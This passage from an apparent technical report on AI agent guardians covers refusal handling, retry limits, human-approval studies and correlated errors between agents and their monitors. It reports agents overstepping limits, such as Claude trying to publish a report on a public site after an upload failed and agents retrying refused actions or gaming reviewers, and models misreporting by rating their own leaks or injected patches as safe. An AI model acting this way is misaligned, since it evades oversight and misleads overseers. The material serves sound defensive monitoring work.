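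Some refusals lead the agent to rewrite the action in a form the guardian can check. For example, the classifier blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value it cannot determine. If the agent resubmits the command with the exact path written out, that block no longer applies, and the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

Codex also receives a rationale with each refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex continued and found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. "Acceptable" is OpenAI's description, and the report doesn't explain how the company judged whether a solution was acceptable.

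An agent whose first action is refused or fails may try something worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The guardian therefore has to review the alternative as strictly as the original action.

Retrying is only one of the possible responses:

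| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | The agent looks for a safer route | The new route may also be dangerous |
| Dry run | The system reports what the action would change, without changing it | Some services don't offer one, and conditions may change before the real run |
| Rollback | The system undoes earlier steps of the task | It cannot recall leaked data and may erase newer work |
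| Escalation | A person decides | The person may be absent or inattentive |
| Termination | The agent's run ends | The task may be left half-finished |

A dry run is useful when a command's effects are unclear, but if the question is what the user wanted, it is better to ask a person. Terminating the agent is mainly for cases where it keeps pursuing an outcome the guardian has refused.

### Limiting repeated refusals

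Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users cannot change either limit. Anthropic says repeated refusals usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, but the limits also guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful.

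Each new attempt gives the guardian another chance to make a mistake. With a miss rate of 17% and independent attempts, an agent would get a dangerous action through within three attempts 43% of the time, and within 20 attempts 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a guardian that blocks a dangerous deletion once will probably block it again. But these figures are more accurate for an agent that tries a different method each time.

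In the original design of March 2026, Claude Code ended the process at the limit if nobody was present to ask. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. An overnight job can therefore keep running after several false blocks, but its attempts are no longer capped. A cautious operator could add a cap in the program that launches the agent.

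In recent versions of Claude Code, unattended runs start in manual mode by default. In that mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the operator has set up a rule or another program to approve it.

Codex also stops automatically after repeated refusals, partly to reduce the chance that the agent will game its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many refusals trigger the stop.

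### When stopping halfway does harm

Leaving a database alone is usually safe, but not if the agent is halfway through changing it. Anthropic's incident log includes attempts to run *migrations*, which change a database's structure, in production. Auto mode now blocks production migrations by default. If a user authorises one, the guardian can still do damage by refusing a later step.

Suppose an agent is changing how an online shop stores its orders:

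1. It creates a new table with the new layout.
2. It copies the existing orders into the new table.
3. It renames the old table from "orders" to "orders_old".
4. It renames the new table to "orders".

If the guardian approves the first three steps and refuses the fourth, the shop has no table called "orders", and every purchase fails until someone fixes it. Ending the agent's run at that point would leave nothing working on a repair.

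The guardian should therefore decide on steps 3 and 4 together, before either runs. Many databases can also run them as a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the steps can't be grouped, the agent should submit a way to undo each one for the guardian to approve in advance. Here, the undo step is to rename "orders_old" back to "orders". Similarly, the guardian in the Black-Box Simplex design for aircraft accepts a command only as part of a plan that ends somewhere safe.

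Undo steps can become unsafe. For example, if customers have placed orders since a database switched to a new table, going back to the old table would lose those orders.

Retrying can be harmful as well. If a connection fails after the model completes a tool call but before it finishes its response, Claude Code does not resend the request, because the same calls might run twice. Instead, it keeps the completed calls and continues from their results, according to Anthropic's error guide. In the shop's migration, running step 2 twice could duplicate every order.

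### Failing closed and its cost

If a guardian crashes or responds too slowly, a system that fails closed treats the missing verdict as a refusal. When Anthropic's server reviews the actions but returns no verdict on one of them, Claude Code refuses that action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn.

If an action is blocked whenever the guardian doesn't answer, the agent depends on the guardian being available. A guardian that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and during that time the agent can do nothing that needs review. If the agent's job is to repair a failed service, that downtime prolongs the failure. A short time limit for verdicts blocks safe actions when the guardian is slow, while a long one keeps the agent waiting.

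Failing closed is still the right default for starting a new action on data that can safely wait. If a task is already under way when a verdict fails to arrive, the safer response may be to run an undo step that the guardian approved earlier. The executor must store its own copy of that approval, because it can't query a guardian that is down.

Taking control of an aircraft can itself be the wrong action. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Not starting a recovery leaves the pilot in control, so it is reasonable only when there is a pilot. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a machine-learning autopilot that also relies on a person, with an automatic recovery function as the first fallback and the pilot as the second.

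### Testing people against auto mode

A person is a good last resort only if they are paying attention. The F-16 student was unconscious, and the operator of Uber's test car was distracted. A developer reading a prompt has more time than either of them had, but may still decide carelessly.

Anthropic compared auto mode with people in a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

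| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers allowed, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than auto mode stopped by itself, and 76 points more than the testers did.

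People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the testers had little need for private knowledge that an owner might have, such as that a server with an ordinary name holds customer records.

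The comparison also lacks a false-block rate. Auto mode had a low false-block rate in Anthropic's earlier test, so it probably did not score well just by refusing nearly everything, but nobody measured both kinds of error for people and auto mode on the same prompts.

The gap is large enough that auto mode would probably still outperform people in a more carefully designed test with commands this obvious, and Anthropic's comparison of flagged production sessions supports this. The result is much weaker evidence about a careful owner reviewing a subtle case. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

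### Why people approve so much

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. These rates don't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were harmless. The study is better evidence of carelessness, because every tester had a dangerous command to find.

Part of the problem is that approval prompts tell the user too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that most prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. Previews of file changes and summaries of plans give the user more information, but products mostly use them for other decisions.

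*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted in both groups. One prompt showed only the command "python3 setup.py" and not the code in the script. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval prompts prevent damage.

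Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell command.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger. But the difference suggests that people do think about their answer when asked about the direction of the work.

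*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Their most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

In the same survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

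People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven action types.

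The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and it can't establish causes. A quick approval may also be sensible for a familiar, harmless action. Still, the results offer little evidence that warning developers about incidents will make them better reviewers.

People who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the action types, including destructive commands, without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and they recommend that agents preview an action's effects in a similar way. Nobody in the survey tested such a preview, so its benefit is still a hypothesis.

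### Which decisions to keep for people

The guardian should ask a person to decide when the decision depends on information it can't get, such as what the user meant or whether the owner accepts a permanent loss. It should handle everything else itself. Its questions must be rare enough that the person will read them.

In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex actions, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three, so a person can spend several minutes on each.

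In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. Having the user approve a plan at the start resolves much of the ambiguity. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally cannot edit the source until the user approves its plan, and the user can then let it proceed in auto mode. The guardian still has to check each action, because a sensible plan can include a command aimed at the wrong server.

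A user can also set an *ask rule* for particular commands, which requires the user's approval before they run, even in auto mode. Telling the agent to "wait until I review before deploying" also makes the classifier block deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code condenses long conversations and may remove that message, so an ask rule is safer.

Given the results of the tester study, builders should require both the guardian's approval and a person's for the most serious actions. Claude Code's ask rules instead send a matching action to the user without having the classifier review it first. The person's answer can settle whether the owner consented, but it should not override a rule that applies whatever the user wants.

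The question should include the exact target, what the action would change and whether anyone could undo it. For the PocketOS deletion, a useful prompt would have explained that the volume held the live customer database, that deleting it would also erase the backups, and that the task concerned only staging. A busy developer would have learned very little from a raw call containing a storage identifier. The question should also specify what happens if nobody answers. The default should be to refuse the PocketOS deletion and, in the shop's half-finished migration, to put the old table back.

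## Establishing that the guardian is independent

In Anthropic's tester study, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both auto mode and the human testers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 100 would have. Such a small excess is plausible because a person and a language model are very different reviewers. An agent and a guardian that are both language models have more in common, and the guardian gives no protection when it makes the same mistake as the agent.

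### What the policy and the guardian may share

A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause makes both the policy and the guardian fail. To look for such causes, a builder can check four things that the two may share:

| What they share | How one cause could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Builder and owner | One team misreads a requirement and builds the mistake into both, or one administrator switches both off |
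| Hardware and code | A server crashes, or a fault in a common library gives both a wrong value |
| Model | Two models trained on similar data misjudge the same unusual case |
| Information | A wrong label in a database leads both to treat production storage as staging |

A guardian can be independent in some respects and not in others. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, but Anthropic builds both the agent and the classifier, both are Claude models by default, and both read the project's standing instructions. If those instructions wrongly describe a live server as a test server, switching the guardian to another company's model won't correct the error.

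Volvo's emergency braking system was built by a different company from Uber's driving system and used different sensors, but it was off when the car hit a woman in Tempe. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a guardian is independent unless its builder specifies in what respect.

### Separation in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have written detailed rules about how separate a safety system must be from the system it protects against. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers: a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that tries to correct problems while the plant keeps running, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor if they persist. Engineers build all three carefully, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system differs from the control system in function and construction, but they don't count that difference as strong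 assurance. The limitation system mainly helps by reducing the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

For US nuclear plants, the basic rule is Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria in the federal regulations. According to a summary by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the plant must still have a protection system that meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence after any single control component fails, or after a component that serves both control and protection fails or is taken out of service. Connections between the control and protection systems must not significantly impair safety.

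So the rule permits some sharing, but the designer then has more to prove. Suppose a plant's protection system uses four pressure sensors, and the control system also uses one of them. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system may raise the pressure, and the protection system loses one of its four readings just when the plant needs protection. The designer has to show that the other three are enough.

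An international standard for nuclear plants, IEC 60709, considers four means of separation, which it takes from the requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency. GlobalSpec reproduces the list. Each has a rough counterpart for software agents:

| Means of separation | What it guards against | Counterpart for an agent's guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | One fire or flood destroys both systems | Run the guardian on a different machine |
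| Electrical isolation | A fault in one circuit spreads to another | Give the guardian its own process, credentials and computing quota |
| Functional independence | One system needs the other in order to do its job | Let the guardian reach a verdict without the agent's help |
| Independence of communication | Bad messages from one system disrupt the other | Accept requests only in a fixed format |

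These requirements have legal force because US regulations incorporate IEEE 603, the industry's main standard for nuclear safety systems. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* refers to the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. A companion standard (IEEE, 2018) explains how to achieve independence through physical separation and electrical isolation.

The rules on data are the most relevant to AI. Under the draft guidance in the NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* (2007), a safety channel must not depend on information from outside its division (its own separate set of safety equipment). Most of the detailed communication rules don't apply to systems where data travels only one way between safety and non-safety equipment. In such a system, a control room display can show what a safety channel measures but can't send anything back.

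Another draft of the NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* calls for every message to follow a predetermined format, with each item always in the same position. It also calls for incoming data to be stored in fixed memory locations, separate from outgoing data. In 2023 the NRC incorporated the finished guidance into its guide on computers in safety systems.

A rule engine that receives payments through a form with fixed fields can follow the same principle, but a language-model guardian can follow it only in part because it has to interpret an agent's free-text shell commands. Withholding tool results from the guardian, as Claude Code does, reduces the untrusted text it reads, but not to a few numbers in known positions.

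Factories and chemical plants also separate control from safety so that engineers can change the control system freely, validate the safety system more easily, and restrict more tightly who can alter the safety system, according to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group concerned with safety standards. These reasons apply to agents too, but a guardian that uses the agent's model may change whenever that model does, and its builders then have to validate it again.

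Even in this field the vocabulary is unsettled. The World Nuclear Association includes separation among the concepts that regulators often define vaguely or inconsistently.

### How correlated errors add up

Separation keeps a fault in the policy from spreading to the guardian, but the two can still make the same mistake even with no connection between them.

Suppose the policy errs on 1% of tasks and the guardian would misjudge 10%. If the errors are independent, they coincide on 1% of 10%, or 0.1% of tasks. In general, the share depends on the *correlation* ρ between the errors, which is zero when they are unrelated and positive when they tend to occur together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two reviewers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

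P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.10, the first term is 0.001. The square roots are about 0.0995 and 0.3, so a correlation of 0.2 adds 0.2 × 0.0995 × 0.3 ≈ 0.006. The total is about 0.007, seven times the figure for independent errors.

| Correlation | Tasks on which both are wrong | Share of the policy's errors that the guardian misses |
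|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.70% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | nearly 100% |

If a policy errs on 1% of tasks and its guardian misjudges 10%, the correlation between their errors can be at most about 0.3. At that value, the guardian misjudges every case that the policy gets wrong. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore about two-thirds of the maximum. In 100,000 tasks, the policy makes 1,000 errors. An independent guardian would catch 900 of them, and a guardian with a correlation of 0.2 would catch about 300. The two guardians would look equally good on ordinary tasks, since each misjudges 10%, so only a test on the policy's own errors would tell them apart.

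### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate people write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The method is appealing because independent failures rarely coincide. If two versions, or *channels*, each fail on one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand only once in 100 million (10⁻⁸).

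Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program already tested on several million.

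Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

In the published counts, a program failed on average on 702 of the million tests, and a pair of programs failed together on 13. Adding a second program therefore eliminated about 98% of the failures, provided that the system could tell which program was right. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together on 0.36 tests, so multiplying the failure rates would have understated joint failures by a factor of about 36.

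About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another fail in 37 of those same cases. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made several mistakes that others had made.

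Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and that testing may remove the random mistakes and leave the shared ones. Their experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they stress that it doesn't show multiple versions are useless.

Two channels are more likely to fail together if some demands are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 1% of the hard demands and never on the easy ones. Each channel's overall failure rate is then 10⁻⁴. Even if the channels fail independently of each other on hard demands, both fail on 1% × 1% × 1% of all demands, which is 10⁻⁶. That is a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. The rate is higher because each channel fails only on hard demands, where the other is also more likely to fail.

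Engineers can't establish independence by testing a particular pair of channels. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Demonstrating a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ would take hundreds of millions of realistic tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared faults. Running the same language model with a reworded prompt is arguably such a minor difference.

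Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same problem with machine learning. A human-driven car in San Francisco once knocked a pedestrian beneath a self-driving Cruise car, which dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a case, so a second perception system with different training data might also have failed. They add that developers seem to keep finding such cases as they collect more data.

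### A guardian that may have no faults

Multiplying is legitimate in one situation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too complex for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor could reasonably give some probability that its design had no faults.

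Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Applied to a policy and a guardian, their argument goes as follows:

1. A dangerous action runs only if the policy proposes it and the guardian fails to stop it.
2. A perfect guardian never fails, so the guardian must be imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect guardian misses every dangerous action.
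4. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that the policy fails and the guardian is imperfect.
5. Whether the guardian is imperfect was settled when its engineers finished it. The policy's failure on one particular task gives no information about that, so the two probabilities multiply.

P(system fails) ≤ P(policy fails) × P(guardian is imperfect)

This argument requires the events "the policy fails on this task" and "the guardian contains a fault" to be independent, given that both probabilities are known. It doesn't require the policy's failures to be independent of the guardian's failures, which is the assumption Knight and Leveson refuted. Hard cases no longer matter, because step 3 already assumes that an imperfect guardian fails on all of them.

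Suppose an agent proposes a payment above its limit in one task in 1,000, and the guardian is a short program that compares the amount with the limit. If its engineers have good grounds to be 99% confident that the program has no faults, the probability that a task results in an over-limit payment is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and a person's estimates of them may be linked. An assessor who watches the policy fail in testing may suspect that its developers misread the requirements, and so lose confidence in the guardian too. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a separate term, C, for causes that would defeat both:

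P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(policy fails) × P(guardian is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear plants. With the other figures from the payment example, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the figures for the policy and the guardian to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because C would stay the same. Past a certain point, more work on the guardian's code reduces the total by almost nothing, and effort is better spent on the requirements and the shared parts. In the payment example, C includes the possibility that an invoice is in a different currency and both the agent and the guardian read the amount as dollars.

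Another method, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not assume that the estimates are independent, but its conclusion is weaker. They summarize it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the policy's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the guardian's probability of imperfection is also below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

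An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a common cause can get past a separate monitor. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between tanks, and the one judged "healthiest" sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the healthier one couldn't send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

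The monitor had its own access to the fuel levels, but its alarm passed through logic that relied on the fuel computers. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy. They conclude that a monitor should check properties of the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to check which data a command would destroy as well as whether the command is correctly formatted.

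The bound has two limits that matter for software agents. First, it assumes that tasks arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. If an attacker can make the agent propose a dangerous action at will, the policy's failure probability is effectively 1, and the bound rises to the probability that the guardian is imperfect, which is 1% in the payment example. Second, the bound covers only misses. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from needless interventions separately, and that risk doesn't shrink when dangerous situations are rare.

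### Why the bound does not cover a language-model guardian

Nobody can claim that a language model is possibly perfect. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions in Anthropic's test, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound then equals the policy's own failure probability, so adding the guardian does not lower it.

That is too pessimistic, since the classifier blocked the other 83%. But to count those refusals in the guardian's favour, a builder has to drop the assumption that an imperfect guardian always fails, which brings back the problem of hard cases. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts the simple product to cases where one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect. A builder using two language models needs the correlation formula and a measured correlation.

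### Shared mistakes between language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
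| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with people's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. These ratings are subjective, so some of the correlation may reflect reasonable disagreement between models and people.

Having the same developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Kim and colleagues also estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 13 points more of their wrong answers on Helm, roughly six times the effect of a common developer. A builder who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence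 than expected.

Two models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same link with capability by a different method. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the paper introduces a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 for complete agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate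 groups, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

Both studies also tested models as judges, which is closer to a guardian's job. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrates models more accurate than itself because it can't recognize the right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A guardian much weaker than its agent might block sound actions it doesn't understand.

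Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67%, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

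These results come mostly from exam questions and models that are now old. Goel and colleagues also note that they found an association but did not establish a cause. Neither study measured how often an agent and its guardian misjudge the same deletion. The trend with capability should still concern builders, because both agents and guardians have become much more capable since.

### Looking inside the model

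A guardian could also use a *probe* to read a model's internal state instead of its written answer. This probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers inside the model as it processes the statement. (It is unrelated to the probe Claude Code uses to scan tool results.) Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, and their probes would then share fewer mistakes than their written answers do.

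Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of pair and dataset. The main measure was *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept. To compare the written answers fairly with the probes, the researchers adjusted the answers to match the probes' acceptance rate.

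| | False agreement | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the written answers because they made fewer errors. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written answers. A second type of probe gave a similar result. When the better of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time, so checking for disagreement missed most of its mistakes.

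The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples but gave the models no such training for their written answers. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. Judging another model's output may produce more correlated errors than judging fixed claims, as Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge, so the figures could understate the problem for a guardian.

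### A model judging its own actions

The simplest guardian is the agent itself, asked afterwards whether its action was safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role, on coding tasks and on tasks that involve tools such as email. Each model rated the same action in two settings, once when it appeared in a new conversation as material from the user and once when it appeared as something the model had just done.

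On the coding tasks, when the model rated patches in a new conversation, the chance that a patch that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed was 99%. The chance fell to 89% when the model rated its patch within the same response, and to 92% when it did so in the next response. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which is especially bad for a guardian. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

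Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. The effect came from the action's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. A developer who tests such a guardian on a fixed set of other people's code may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own code.

Reviewing the action in a new conversation removes this bias with very little extra effort, even if the reviewer is the same model. Claude Code and Codex both do this by sending the proposed action to a reviewer with its own context. A reviewer that is the same model still has the same blind spots, because it has the same training.

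### What a different model family buys

Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With the probes in the table above, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates of false agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. The small reduction disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

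The formula explains much of this. The models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that rate about half of the false agreement would occur by chance anyway. Using a model from a different family can't reduce that half. When errors are rarer, correlation accounts for more of the false agreement, reaching six-sevenths in the example with error rates of 1% and 10%.

| Guardian | Error rate | Correlation with the policy | Tasks on which both are wrong |
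|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.2 | 0.70% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.144 | 0.53% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.2 | 0.48% |

The second row assumes that using a guardian from a different model family cuts the correlation by the same proportion as in the study, which nobody has shown for agents and guardians. If it does, switching families removes about a quarter of the joint errors, a worthwhile gain. Halving the guardian's error rate removes slightly more, so a builder who accepts a less accurate model to get a different family could easily end up with more joint errors.

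A guardian from another company has benefits that these figures don't measure. One provider's outage or faulty update is less likely to affect both models, and the company that profits from the agent's success no longer controls the guardian. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such a guardian would also be less lenient towards the agent's mistakes.

Using a guardian model from a different company does not prevent the guardian and the agent from relying on the same information. If a guardian's only information about the PocketOS volume had been the agent's belief that it belonged to staging, a model from any company would probably have approved the deletion. A separate source of evidence, such as Railway's own records, can therefore be more useful than a separate model.

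## Combining several reviewers

Suppose a company's agent proposes to pay a supplier, and three strong language models from different developers check the payment against the same invoice e-mail. If someone has forged that e-mail to include their own bank account, the payment matches the invoice and all three models approve it. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, counts such a panel as only one guardian. Three cheaper models would be safer if each checked a different record, such as the invoice, the company's own vendor database and the supplier's portal, because the forged e-mail would mislead only one.

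He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated panels of three reviewers in which two approvals were enough for an action to run. When one record was wrong, three different models that shared it approved 96.8% of unsafe actions, while three copies of one model with separate records approved 6.7%. The simulation used programmed error rates rather than real models, so the figures only illustrate those assumptions. He and Yu also proved that adding reviewers doesn't help if the number of approvals required stays the same. If an action needs three approvals and one wrong record reaches three reviewers, those three can still approve the action after ten more reviewers join.

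### Safe rules and live rules

An *approval rule* determines whether an action runs, based on the guardians' verdicts. The rule is *safe* if it never allows a bad action and *live* if it never blocks a good one. It is easy to design a rule that has only one of these properties.

Suppose three guardians each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve an action, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get through, but 5.9% of harmless ones are blocked. If two approvals are enough, 2.8% of dangerous actions get through and about 0.1% of harmless ones are blocked. A *weighted vote* gives more weight to more accurate guardians, and it is the best possible rule when errors are independent. One common method weights each guardian by the logarithm of its odds of being right, so a guardian that is right 90% of the time counts more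 than five times as much as one that is right 60% of the time.

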